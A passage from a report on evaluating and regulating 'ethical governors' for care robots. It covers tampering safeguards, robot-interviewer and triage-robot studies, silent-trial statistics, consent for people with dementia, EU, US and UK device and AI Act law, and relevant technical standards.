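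Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledge that the result is unsurprising, because a robot needs much the same information about people to help them as to harm them. They conclude that the risk of tampering casts serious doubt on whether safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all. That conclusion seems too strong for a governor like Shim and Arkin's, which chooses from a short list of sentences and gestures and can't plan new ways to mislead someone. But a corrupted version could still withhold safety warnings or keep rebuking a patient, and neither would look like a breakdown.

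Vanderelst and Winfield recommend that robots have no ethics settings that users or support engineers can change. This conflicts with letting patients switch off a rule they find humiliating. A reasonable compromise is to let patients choose among settings the team has already tested, while keeping the safety rule and the underlying rule file locked. De Sanctis and colleagues' design lets staff replace the rules, so it would need particularly strict control over who may do so.

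Encryption and a check against a secure server would make tampering harder. In one scheme described by Vanderelst and Winfield, a robot that fails the check keeps running without its ethical rules. A care robot in that state would miss every intervention without warning anyone, so it should also alert staff and stop any task that depends on the governor. Before each session, trial staff should confirm that the robot is running the exact version tested earlier, which would catch accidental changes as well as malicious ones.

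### A robot interviewer with a hidden operator

The project that produced Shim and Arkin's governor also tested whether people with Parkinson's would talk to a robot about their health. In *Are Robots Ready for Administering Health Status Surveys?* (2015), Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen recruited 17 cognitively intact people in the early to moderate stages of the disease. A Nao robot gave each participant half of a standard quality-of-life questionnaire, and a graduate student in occupational therapy gave the other half. About half of the participants started with the robot.

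A researcher controlled the Nao from out of sight. The robot could ask the questions, make introductory and closing remarks, and choose from 48 stock phrases such as "That sounds difficult". The student had to keep to the same phrases. The team excluded four interviews in which the robot malfunctioned, so the results cover 13 people.

| Participants' ratings, from 1 to 5 | Robot | Human | Difference in standard deviations |
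|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood | 4.22 | 4.61 | 0.84 |
| Feeling capable and in control | 4.17 | 4.30 | 0.28 |
| Emotional bond with the interviewer | 3.87 | 4.78 | 1.05 |
| Interviewer's efforts to build rapport | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.96 |

Participants liked the robot, and nine of the 13 gave it the lowest possible score for creepiness, but they preferred the human. The differences in bond and rapport were statistically significant. The paper reports a p-value of .10 for mood, but the test statistic, t(12) = −3.03, corresponds to a p-value of about .01, so that difference was probably significant too.

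Briggs and colleagues conclude that the robot was as good as a human at maintaining dignity, mainly because participants felt equally little embarrassment with both. The study was too small to establish this, because with 13 people and an average difference of zero, the 95% confidence interval still extends about 0.6 standard deviations in each direction. The situation was also very different from one in which a robot tells a patient to calm down in front of his wife, since this robot asked questions, including about embarrassment in public, and made sympathetic remarks with no caregiver present.

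The four malfunctions deserve more attention than they got. They affected 24% of interviews (confidence interval about 10% to 47%), even though a human was making the robot's decisions. Researchers can reasonably exclude malfunctions when they study how people react to a working robot. In a trial of a robot meant for a clinic, they should count malfunctions as failures and ask the affected patients what the breakdown was like.

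*Reactions of People with Parkinson’s Disease to a Robot Interviewer*, an earlier paper on the same study, reports that many participants gave the robot one-word answers but talked at length to the student. When asked whether they had a partner, for instance, they might tell the student that their spouse had died but answer the robot with only "No", which gave it no cue to express sympathy. One participant considered the robot a fancy tape recorder. Another found it intimidating, though it was only 58 centimetres tall.

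The video analysis casts doubt on the governor's rule against being too quiet, which treats silence as a sign of withdrawal. During the questionnaire, one participant spoke six times to the robot and 81 times to the student, while another spoke 16 times to the robot and four times to the student. Yet their opinions of the two interviewers were similar. Briggs and colleagues concluded that talkativeness and eye contact don't reveal how much a person with Parkinson's likes the robot, though the analysis was preliminary.

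A trial in which a hidden operator controls the robot shows a best case, since a person understands slurred speech better than a robot can interpret it with current sensors. If researchers record the sensor data and each decision the operator makes, they can later run the governor on the recordings and see where it would have acted differently from the operator.

### The ALMI robot in a home-like setting

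The ALMI project used a TIAGo robot, made by PAL Robotics, for home care and chose its tasks with an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. According to PAL Robotics' *Project ALMI pilots*, the robot in the final demonstration gave step-by-step spoken instructions, handed over ingredients and utensils, and said where to find things it couldn't reach. It could also resume a task after an interruption. Calinescu and colleagues show stills from a video of the robot helping with cooking and attending to a user after a simulated fall.

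The experiments that took measurements dealt mainly with movement. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes tests in simulation and in a home-like setting, where the robot fetched objects while a person moved around the same space. The software represented the home as a network of locations and gave each route a length, a risk level and a probability that the robot would get through. As the team made the person's movements less predictable, the robot chose longer but safer routes. If no route was safe enough, it waited or asked the person to move.

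These accounts don't report any trial with people from the Barcelona centre, or any physical test of the rules about assent and emergency calls. The prototype is therefore evidence that a robot can do the physical parts of the job around a person, but not that rule R3′ works when someone is on the floor. Testing the rule would require actors who fall, refuse help, mumble or don't respond, and a dummy phone line in place of the emergency service.

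Requests from the navigation software, such as "Please move to the left," are also small interventions. A person with cognitive impairment may turn the wrong way or become anxious, so the team should test these requests with the intended users as carefully as the governor's script.

### Silent trials

A study of DAISY at Scarborough Hospital in England comes closest to a silent trial of a care robot with real patients. DAISY is a humanoid robot that collects symptoms and vital signs in the emergency department and writes a triage report. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), gives a target of 100 patients, though Clinical Trials Finder's *DAISY* lists 150.

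Each patient spends up to 30 minutes with the robot in a private cubicle, then returns to the same place in the queue. The report becomes study data, and researchers compare it with the clinician's documented opinion. An observer stays in the cubicle but steps in only if the patient asks. The study mainly aims to find out whether patients accept the system. The registration, last edited in June 2025, lists no results.

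Feng and colleagues analysed the SLEEC rules for DAISY, among other systems, but DAISY's trial registration doesn't mention any software that enforces those rules. The trial also excludes patients who are barely conscious or need urgent resuscitation. Good results would therefore provide little evidence about the patients for whom a triage error is most dangerous.

Earlier work on the prototype had found problems that would not appear in a simulation with clean data. The University of York's *Outcomes* page reports that patients made errors even with simple devices. Hair got in the way of forehead thermometers, and people used blood-pressure monitors incorrectly. Hospital records were a poor test oracle because they often gave the final diagnosis, reached after further tests, instead of the triage assessment the team needed for comparison.

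The history filter in Shim and Arkin's design would complicate a silent trial of an intervening governor, because it bars the governor from repeating a response that hasn't ended the violation. In a silent trial nobody hears the response, so the violation will often continue, and the governor will wrongly rule out one response after another. As a result, its log will understate how much the robot would have said. Testers should switch the filter off, or record decisions both with and without it.

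The other complication is that patients could be harmed. If the governor detects that a caregiver is about to hand over the wrong drug, the researchers can't allow the mistake just to keep the data clean. A trained observer has to be in the room with authority to step in, unlike the observer in the DAISY study. The observer shouldn't see the governor's decisions, because they may influence the observer's judgement about when help is needed.

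The length of a silent trial depends on how often patients need an intervention. Suppose testers expect a sensitivity of 90% and want to know it to within five percentage points. They need about

*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

episodes in which someone should have stepped in. If such an episode occurs once every 100 minutes, that takes 230 hours of recordings. Episodes from the same patient also tend to resemble one another, so the number has to rise by the design effect:

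design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of episodes per patient and ρ is how strongly they are correlated. With seven episodes per patient and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.2. The trial then needs about 304 episodes from 44 patients, instead of 138 from 20.

Needless interventions are much easier to count than dangerous drug errors. At three an hour, 30 hours would produce about 90, enough to put the true rate between roughly 2.4 and 3.7 an hour if they occur independently. If a dangerous drug error occurred every 100 hours, collecting 138 would take 13,800 hours. It makes more sense to estimate the safety rule's sensitivity in staged scenes with actors, and use the silent trial to measure how often the rule fires without cause.

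### When the robot starts to act

A stop button protects patients better from a robot's arm movements than from its speech, because by the time a nurse reaches for the button, the robot has already told the patient to calm down. In the first supervised sessions, staff could instead approve each line on a tablet before the robot speaks. Safety warnings should skip this step because the delay could be harmful. Every line that staff reject and every use of the stop button should count as a possible failure of the governor, even if the patient noticed nothing.

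Safeguards can also remove the difficulty that a trial was meant to test. *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (2024) describes work with a social robot at the Broca hospital. The ethical approval kept the robot out of the main waiting room so that patients who didn't want to interact with it wouldn't feel unwelcome. The robot instead worked in a side room of less than 20 square metres, where navigation was trivial. The team tested navigation in their laboratories and, when possible, in the hospital without patients. The restriction was sensible, but it left navigation in a busy waiting room untested.

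Researchers often improve a robot during an early trial. In *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot*, the team updated the dialogue system of an ARI robot over successive waves of tests in a geriatric institution, and participants found it easier to use. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for early clinical evaluations of AI decision support, asks researchers to report such changes and their timing. This information is essential for a governor because a new threshold can change its error rates. Researchers should freeze the rules within each wave and report the waves separately.

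Researchers should decide in advance what results would justify a larger trial. *Evaluating a Social Robot Reception Service in an Italian Geriatric Hospital*, a trial protocol, uses recruitment rate, session completion rate and data completeness as criteria, alongside satisfaction and usability. A trial of a governor also needs safety limits, such as a requirement to suspend a rule after two interventions that leave a patient distressed. Even if none of the 100 patients in a small trial comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%.

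A formal investigation, which has its own legal requirements, should test whether the governor helps. To isolate the governor's effect, both groups should have the same robot in the room, with the governor acting in one group and only recording in the other. By contrast, *Evaluating usability and acceptance of a socially assistive robot supported cognitive training*, a randomised pilot with inpatients who had depression, compared a group that had a Pepper robot with a group that had only a tablet. The robot group rated usability higher, but the robot also gave motivational feedback, which may explain the difference.

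Such a trial could need many patients. Detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group at the usual 80% power. But if only one patient in four triggers an intervention and the others get no benefit, the average improvement is a quarter as large. The trial then needs about 16 times as many people, or roughly 1,000 per group. Researchers could reduce this number by recruiting patients and caregivers whose silent-trial recordings show frequent need for help, though the results would then apply only to people like them.

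### Consent, especially when a patient can't give it

The DAISY trial and Briggs and colleagues' study both required participants to give informed consent themselves. This protects people who can't consent, but it also excludes them from the evidence. The ALMI robot is for people with cognitive impairment, and its most difficult rule concerns someone on the floor who may be unable to answer. A trial that includes only people with full capacity can't show how that rule works for people without it.

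The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement of medical research ethics, allows research with people who can't consent if a legally authorised representative agrees. If the research is unlikely to benefit them personally, it must also aim to help the group they belong to, be impossible to carry out with people who can consent, and involve only minimal risk and burden. Researchers must still seek the person's own assent and respect a refusal. These conditions are a strong reason to finish the earlier stages of testing a governor with people who can consent. Tests of wording and volume can start with that group, but tests of how the robot recognises confusion must eventually include people who can't consent.

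Caregivers have to consent too, since the microphones record them and the governor may evaluate their conduct. An employer's agreement is not enough, and a paid caregiver should be able to refuse without consequences at work. In the hidden-operator stage, people may tell a machine things they wouldn't tell a stranger in the next room. Researchers can therefore tell participants beforehand that staff will see and hear the whole session, and wait until afterwards to explain who controlled the robot.

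Consent given at the start may not last through a trial of several weeks, particularly if the patient has dementia. Staff should check at each session whether the patient still seems willing, with help from someone who can read that patient's masked face or unusual speech. For a person who can no longer explain a refusal, getting up and leaving may be the clearest way to withdraw. Shim and Arkin's governor would ask the patient to come back, so researchers should switch that rule off before the first session.

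## Device, machinery and AI law: which approval a governed robot needs

A company has to work out which laws apply to a governed robot before selling it, or in some cases before testing it with patients. That depends mainly on what the company says the robot is for. The ethical governor makes little difference to which approval route applies.

Two hypothetical robots have the same body and the same governor, whose rules cover shouting, falls and refusals of help. One is a companion robot that chats with care-home residents and reminds them about meals, visitors and medication. The other is an exercise robot that guides people with diabetes through rehabilitation exercises. It stops the session and calls a nurse if a patient's glucose reading is too low.

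| | Companion robot | Exercise robot |
|---|---|---|
| EU product law | Machinery law | Medical Device Regulation, plus some machinery requirements |
| Who assesses it in the EU | Usually the manufacturer | An independent notified body |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Probably no review before sale | Review before sale, probably through the 510(k) or De Novo route |
| Great Britain | Machinery rules | Medical device rules |

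### The stated purpose

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products that their manufacturers intend for medical purposes, such as treating or monitoring a disease or compensating for a disability. The label, instructions and sales material count as evidence of that intention. Providing company and everyday reminders are not medical purposes. But if the brochure claimed that the companion robot reduces agitation in people with dementia, the same robot would probably count as a medical device.

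Shim and Arkin's robot would be a borderline case under medical device law. A company that sold it as a way to compensate for facial masking in Parkinson's disease would be claiming a medical purpose, but a company that promised friendlier conversations probably wouldn't be.

A governor that fails to call for help after a fall does the same harm in either robot, but the companion robot's maker may be able to sell it without any outside check of that rule.

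### Machinery law and device law in Europe

The companion robot has motors and moving parts, so it is machinery. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Under both, most manufacturers assess their own products by analysing the risks, compiling a technical file and declaring that the machine complies. The new regulation also requires them to deal with psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. The reactions of the older people who felt judged by the Nao are therefore relevant to a governor's compliance as well as its design.

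The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for some products, including safety functions that rely on self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. That category doesn't include hand-written rules, but it might include a learned detector that stops the robot's arm when someone comes close.

The exercise robot is a medical device, and its class determines who assesses it. The classes, from lowest to highest risk, are I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that supplies information for treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and it is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health. Continuing to exercise with dangerously low glucose could cause such harm, so class IIb seems likely. If the robot itself adjusted the treatment in response to the readings, a regulator might argue for class III, which includes therapeutic devices that manage the patient through a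 built-in diagnostic function.

The manufacturer of a device in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The manufacturer must supply a risk analysis, software test results and a clinical evaluation, which uses clinical data to establish that the device is safe and performs as intended. For the governor, this evidence would include how often the glucose rule misses a dangerous reading and how often it stops a session needlessly. The robot's moving parts must also meet any machinery requirements that are more specific than those in device law.

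### Is a hand-written rule layer an AI system?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". That appears to exempt a hand-written governor, but the preamble also includes logic-based systems that infer from knowledge people have encoded.

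The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that follows fixed human-programmed rules without machine learning or logic-based inference. They include expert systems that apply rules from human experts to new situations, such as early programs for medical diagnosis. Yet a later passage mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) argues that the guidelines magnify the contradictions in the AI Act's preamble.

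Applied to the governors in earlier sections, the distinction gives different answers:

- A rule that compares loudness with a limit and plays a sentence looks like ordinary software.
- Shim and Arkin's interpreter is harder to classify. It applies fixed if-then rules, but it also matches rules against stored evidence, and the guidelines list matching among the operations that logic-based AI uses.
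- Bremner and colleagues' governor, which predicts the results of several plans and uses logical rules to choose among them, is probably an AI system.

The guidelines are not binding, and they rule out any automatic answer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, weakens the case for a blanket exemption. It created a list of technologies for which notified bodies can seek authorisation, and one entry covers symbolic AI, expert systems and knowledge-based systems. Lawmakers therefore expect some of these systems to need assessment, although the entry doesn't settle whether a particular rule layer qualifies.

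If the governor gets its evidence from a learned speech recogniser, the robot contains an AI system whether or not the rules themselves count as one. The classification of the rules therefore matters less in most care robots. It matters most when a company sells the governor separately, or when all its inputs come from simple sensors.

### Is it a safety component?

AI in a regulated product is high-risk under the Act if it is either the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product requires third-party assessment. A component that is not an AI system can't be high-risk AI, however important it is to safety.

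The 2026 amendment defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience does not qualify. The governor's rules differ on this test:

| Rule | Is its purpose to prevent harm? | Could failure endanger someone? | Likely result |
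|---|---|---|---|
| Call for help after a fall | Yes | Yes | Safety component |
| Stop exercise when glucose is low | Yes | Yes | Safety component |
| Ask a shouting patient to calm down | Not usually | Rarely | Probably not |
| Call back a patient who gets up | Not usually | Yes, if an unsteady patient turns round suddenly | Arguable |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) predate the amendment but interpret "safety function" similarly. They count false positives, false negatives and delays as possible failures, so both missed and needless interventions matter. They also treat psychological trauma as harm to health if it significantly affects someone's ability to do ordinary activities. Repeated rebukes to a frightened person with dementia might meet that threshold, though a single embarrassing remark would not.

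A company might therefore separate the safety rules from the rules about manners, so that it could change the rules about manners more freely. Those changes would have to leave the behavior of the safety rules unaffected. In Shim and Arkin's design, all the rules share one history filter and compete to use the robot's one voice, so a change to a rule about manners could affect whether a safety warning is heard.

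### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act now treats medical devices and machinery differently. The European Union moved machinery to a part of the Act's product list where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this means that in principle a machinery manufacturer doesn't need a separate AI Act assessment.

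Medical devices remain directly subject to the AI Act. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but member states preferred parallel requirements and prevailed. The notified body that assesses the exercise robot as a device will therefore also check it against the AI Act.

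| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for AI in listed uses, including permitted emotion recognition |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing device assessors to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in medical devices, and the matching requirements for machinery |
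| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. If a system has no trained model, the data-quality rules apply only to its test data. That suits a rule-based governor, though its test recordings should still come from people like the intended patients. The amended Act also lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. Providers could then compare error rates across levels of speech impairment, but they must strictly limit access to the data and delete it afterwards.

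The companion robot could also become high-risk because the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, even in a product that needs no outside assessment under machinery law. Under the Act's preamble, detecting a raised voice is not emotion recognition in itself, but becomes so if the system uses the voice to infer an emotion. A governor that only reports loudness to the caregiver is therefore probably outside the category, while one that treats loudness as a sign of anger may be inside it. The 2015 design includes a question about whether the patient is upset, which suggests that it may fall inside the category.

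Monitoring a paid caregiver carries more legal risk. Pettinati and Arkin's model checks for signs that the caregiver lacks empathy. In a care home, which is the caregiver's workplace, the ban on inferring emotions at work would prohibit this unless the medical or safety exception applies. A companion robot with no medical purpose would have to rely on the safety exception, which is a weak justification for judging a caregiver's empathy. A rule against shouting by caregivers would be easier to defend if the robot measured only the shouting.

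Device law may change again. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the medical device rules (European Parliament, 2025). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the proposal would make those rules the primary framework for AI in devices. Agence Europe's *Medical devices, EU Member States support simplification of rules*, published during Cyprus's presidency in the first half of 2026, reported that member states supported the proposal's aims but still had several issues to discuss before adopting a common position. Manufacturers have to plan around the existing regulation until an amendment takes effect.

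### Permission to test with patients

In the EU, a study of the exercise robot's safety or performance is a clinical investigation, which requires ethical review. If the results will be used to support certification, the sponsor must also apply to the national authority. For a non-invasive device in class IIa or IIb, the study can generally start once the authority has validated the application, provided no ethics committee has objected and national law sets no stricter rule. A study of a class III device needs the authority's explicit approval.

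The rules for people who can't consent are stricter than the Declaration of Helsinki. A legal representative must agree, researchers must be unable to get comparable data from people who can consent, and there must be scientific grounds to expect a direct benefit to the participant that outweighs the risks and burdens. In a silent trial, the governor only records its decisions, which gives the participant no obvious benefit. Such a trial with people who have advanced dementia may therefore be unlawful, even though it is safer than letting the robot act. Researchers might solve this by giving participants a real service, such as the exercise sessions, while the governor runs silently, but an ethics committee might object that the benefit comes from the exercise and not from the research.

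The amended AI Act also allows real-world testing of high-risk AI in medical devices before sale, under a testing plan. The rules on clinical investigations still apply. For machinery, each member state decides whether to allow such testing, and must set up a framework with safeguards if it does.

In the US, a study of a device that could seriously endanger participants needs approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board, the American equivalent of an ethics committee. If the device poses no significant risk, the study needs only the board's approval. A study of a robot that stops exercise based on glucose readings could need both approvals if patients rely on the robot, but probably not if a nurse checks every reading independently.

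### The United States

US law also defines a medical device by its intended use. A companion robot that offers general support and makes no claims about disease would probably not need FDA review. It is less clear whether a reminder tied to treating a particular illness would need review, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for many low-risk software functions.

The exercise robot is a device. There are three classes, and three main routes to market:

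| Route | When it applies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is as safe and effective as the earlier one |
| De Novo classification | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | The benefits outweigh the risks, given suitable controls |
| Premarket approval | The device is in class III, the highest-risk class | Valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies |

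An exercise monitor might serve as the earlier device for a 510(k). But if the robot also decides when to stop treatment, the FDA could conclude that it raises new safety questions, and De Novo would then be more suitable. US law exempts some decision-support software, but only if it advises health professionals, so the exemption would not cover a robot that instructs patients directly.

In draft guidance published in January 2025 on AI-enabled device software, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe their models and data, test performance in relevant patient groups, explain how users will understand the output, and plan for monitoring after sale. Much of this advice concerns machine learning, so it fits the robot's speech recogniser better than its rules. The rules would still need ordinary software documentation, including evidence that each one works as specified.

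The FDA accepts simulation as evidence, within limits. Under its 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational modelling, the manufacturer defines the question the model will answer, then assesses how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The more the decision depends on the model and the worse the possible harm, the stronger the evidence for the model must be. If the maker of the exercise robot used a simulation only to choose difficult scenarios for physical tests, a poor model would waste effort, but the physical tests would still supply the evidence. If the simulation were the only evidence that the robot detects dangerous glucose levels, the maker would need to compare its predictions with data from real patients.

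That guidance is for models based on physics or biological mechanisms. It could cover a model of how exercise lowers glucose. It doesn't directly cover a simulated resident scripted to refuse medicine, although the same questions would be sensible to ask. Feeding invented readings to the actual governor, as De Sanctis and colleagues did 750 times, is closer to a software test. Under EU device law, the technical file can also include software tests in simulated surroundings, but a clinical evaluation is still required.

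### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has its own medical device regulations, which derive from older EU law and also depend on a product's intended purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees them, and approved bodies assess higher-risk devices. Great Britain also accepts many devices with EU certification for a transitional period. It has no equivalent of the AI Act, so whether a rule layer counts as AI matters less legally there.

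Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum* on the December 2025 proposal says the amendments would also apply there, with the MHRA as the responsible authority. A company that sells the exercise robot across the UK therefore has to track both EU device law and the separate rules for Great Britain.

### When someone changes a rule

A certificate or clearance covers a particular design. Patients and hospitals will want to adapt the governor, so the manufacturer should decide before approval which changes to allow.

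| Change to the exercise robot | EU device law | AI Act, once it applies | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient picks a setting the maker has already tested | Normal use | No new assessment | Normal use |
| The maker moves a glucose limit within a planned range | The maker assesses the change and reports it if substantial | No new assessment if the original one covered it | No new submission if the FDA has authorised the plan |
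| The maker adds an unplanned safety rule | The notified body reviews a substantial change | New assessment if the change affects compliance or purpose | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| A hospital writes and installs its own rule | The hospital may take on the manufacturer's duties | The hospital may become the legal provider | The hospital may count as a remanufacturer |

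Patient preferences are the easiest to accommodate. The maker can include a fixed menu of options in the approved design, such as speaking more quietly or turning off the rule that calls patients back, and must then show that every permitted combination is safe. Ten on-off settings give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for trials with patients but easy for software to check for conflicts. Granting a request outside the menu would change the approved design.

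In the US, the maker can agree future changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the maker will test them and their likely effects. For the exercise robot, the plan might let the maker set the glucose limit anywhere between 70 and 90 milligrams per decilitre if the new version misses no dangerous reading in a reserved set of recordings and stays below an agreed rate of needless stops. The FDA's guidance on these plans concerns AI-enabled software, but the underlying law covers devices in general, so a plan can cover hand-written rules even if they do not count as AI. A plan to "add rules as hospitals request them" would be too vague, because nobody could test it beforehand.

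The AI Act similarly leaves room for planned changes, since a change is a "substantial modification" only if the original assessment did not foresee it. A hospital that makes such a modification to a high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties. The European Union's 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception could matter to a hospital that adds a safety rule to a companion robot.

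Machinery law is more permissive about small changes. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protective measures. If a care home added a rule about greeting visitors, the change would probably not meet this test, but a rule that sends the robot into bathrooms at night might well create a new hazard.

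If the maker puts the exercise robot on the market before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Adding one safety rule to the robot in 2029 could end that exemption for the whole AI system. This gives companies a reason to leave a known fault uncorrected, although device law still requires them to fix safety problems. A maker that expects to revise the robot's rules would do better to prepare for the full requirements from the start.

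### Has a regulator cleared such a robot?

It is unclear whether any regulator has cleared a care robot with an ethical governor. The governors in earlier sections ran on research prototypes, so they don't show whether any commercial product has one. Searching device registers for the phrase "ethical governor" could easily miss one, because a company might describe the same software as a safety monitor or a set of behavioural constraints. A useful search would first identify care robots in the FDA's clearance, De Novo and approval databases, the EU's EUDAMED database and the MHRA's register, then examine their public documents for rules that can block or trigger actions. Even that search would miss companion robots sold as machinery, since they don't appear in device registers.

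## Technical standards and the safety case

Laws set broad duties, such as reducing risks to patients, and technical standards supply much of the detail. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but it makes approval easier. In the EU, authorities presume that a product meeting a standard listed in the Official Journal also meets the legal requirements that standard covers. None of the main standards for robots or medical devices deals specifically with ethical governors, so a company has to combine standards on safety, process and ethics, which still leave some hazards uncovered.

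### Standards for robots and medical devices

The companion robot from the previous section, which chats and gives reminders, comes under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the second edition covers service robots more generally. According to ISO, the second edition was still a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026, but Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026", so a company should check which edition is in force before paying for tests. Intertek also names UL 3300 as a requirement for North America.

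The draft that ISO (2024) put to a vote has clauses on mental stress and autonomous decisions, both of which are relevant to a governor. Its requirements for control systems deal mostly with the robot's own movement, such as stopping, speed, force and stability, and have no heading for summoning help. The draft also tells designers to consider whether certain data on body dimensions and movement apply to elderly people.

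ISO's draft excludes medical devices, so the exercise robot needs the IEC 60601 family. The general standard, IEC 60601-1, dates from 2005, with amendments in 2012 and 2020. It covers basic safety, such as protection from electric shock and crushing. It also covers essential performance, which means clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. Stopping a session when a patient's glucose is too low could be essential performance. IEC 60601-1-8 sets requirements for alarm systems and would matter if the robot calls a nurse.

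Three other parts of the family deal with robots or autonomy:

- IEC TR 60601-4-1, published by IEC (2017), defines "degree of autonomy" and guides manufacturers through risk management and usability for autonomous equipment. BSI's *PD IEC/TR 60601-4-1* describes it as informative, so it contains nothing to pass or fail.
- IEC 80601-2-78 covers rehabilitation robots. The current version, from IEC (2024), applies to robots that physically interact with an impaired patient to help with movement. A second edition was at the draft stage in mid-2026.
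- IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotically assisted surgical equipment, and IEC (2023) published the current version. It would apply to a surgical robot whose governor blocks a dangerous movement of an instrument.

The exercise robot is a medical device, so ISO 13482 does not apply. The rehabilitation standard probably doesn't apply either if the robot only talks and displays exercises, because it doesn't physically interact with the patient. That leaves the general standard and the guidance on autonomy. The rehabilitation standard would apply if the robot took hold of the patient's arm.

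Functional-safety standards deal with whether a protective function works when needed. The main ones are IEC 61508, which is general, and ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, which are for machinery. ISO's draft standard for service robots uses the approach in the two machinery standards.

### Standards for the development process

The third edition of ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (ISO, 2019). The manufacturer must identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them, and check whether the protective measures create new ones. A governor is itself a protective measure, so that last check should cover its needless interventions. The manufacturer must also set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard does not specify acceptable levels. Makers of products that aren't medical devices can use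 the same process, so it would also suit the companion robot.

ISO/TS 24971-2, which ISO (2026) published in June, gives additional guidance on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning, such as a learned fall detector. It excludes large language models and generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that the robot used to decide whether someone on the floor had answered a question.

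IEC 62304 covers developing and maintaining medical software. The current version is the 2006 edition with a 2015 amendment, and the Johner Institute reports that the second edition may not appear until 2029. Software is class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury, class B if it could lead only to non-serious injury, and class A otherwise. When choosing the class, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail. De Sanctis and colleagues' 750 clean tests would therefore not lower a governor's class, though a separate fall alarm that limits the harm might.

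The rule about falls probably belongs in class C, while the rule about yelling could be in class A. But rules can share components, as they do in Shim and Arkin's design, so engineers should develop both to the class C standard unless they can show that a fault in the yelling rule can't affect the fall rule.

IEC 62304 mainly provides evidence of verification. BSI notes in a draft of the second edition that the standard does not cover validation of the whole product and that assessors determine conformity by inspecting documents. A company could therefore follow the standard and still build a governor with a bad rule. The second edition would also extend the standard to "health software", which could include the companion robot's medication reminders.

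IEC 62366-1 (2015, amended 2020) covers usability. The manufacturer identifies situations where a user's mistake could cause harm, tests early designs, and then evaluates the finished one with representative users. A governor's users include patients, who may mishear a warning, and nurses, who may cancel the wrong alert. Of the three standards, this one is the most likely to expose the problem Wilson and colleagues found, that people with Parkinson's had trouble understanding their robot's speech.

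### Standards for ethics

BS 8611 is a British guide to the ethical design of robots. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) explains that ethical hazards include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. The 2023 revision changed several parts to help users identify ethical risks. An ethical hazard assessment works much like an ordinary risk assessment, but it starts with a wider list of harms. For Shim and Arkin's governor, part of one might look like this:

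| Ethical hazard | How the governor could cause it | Possible measure | How to check the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humiliation | Corrects the patient in front of the caregiver | Remove the rule, or alert the caregiver privately | Ask patients in private after each session |
| Lost autonomy | Calls back a patient who wants to leave | Switch the rule off by default | Ask patients who left whether they felt pressure to stay |
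| Deception | Says "I understand" to an upset patient | Reword the line | Ask patients what they think the robot understands |
| Lost privacy | Keeps a record of shouting that an employer can read | Delete the record after the session | Inspect what remains in storage |
| Over-reliance | Usually warns about wrong drugs, so the caregiver stops checking | Explain which drugs it can't detect | Count the errors that caregivers catch with and without the robot |

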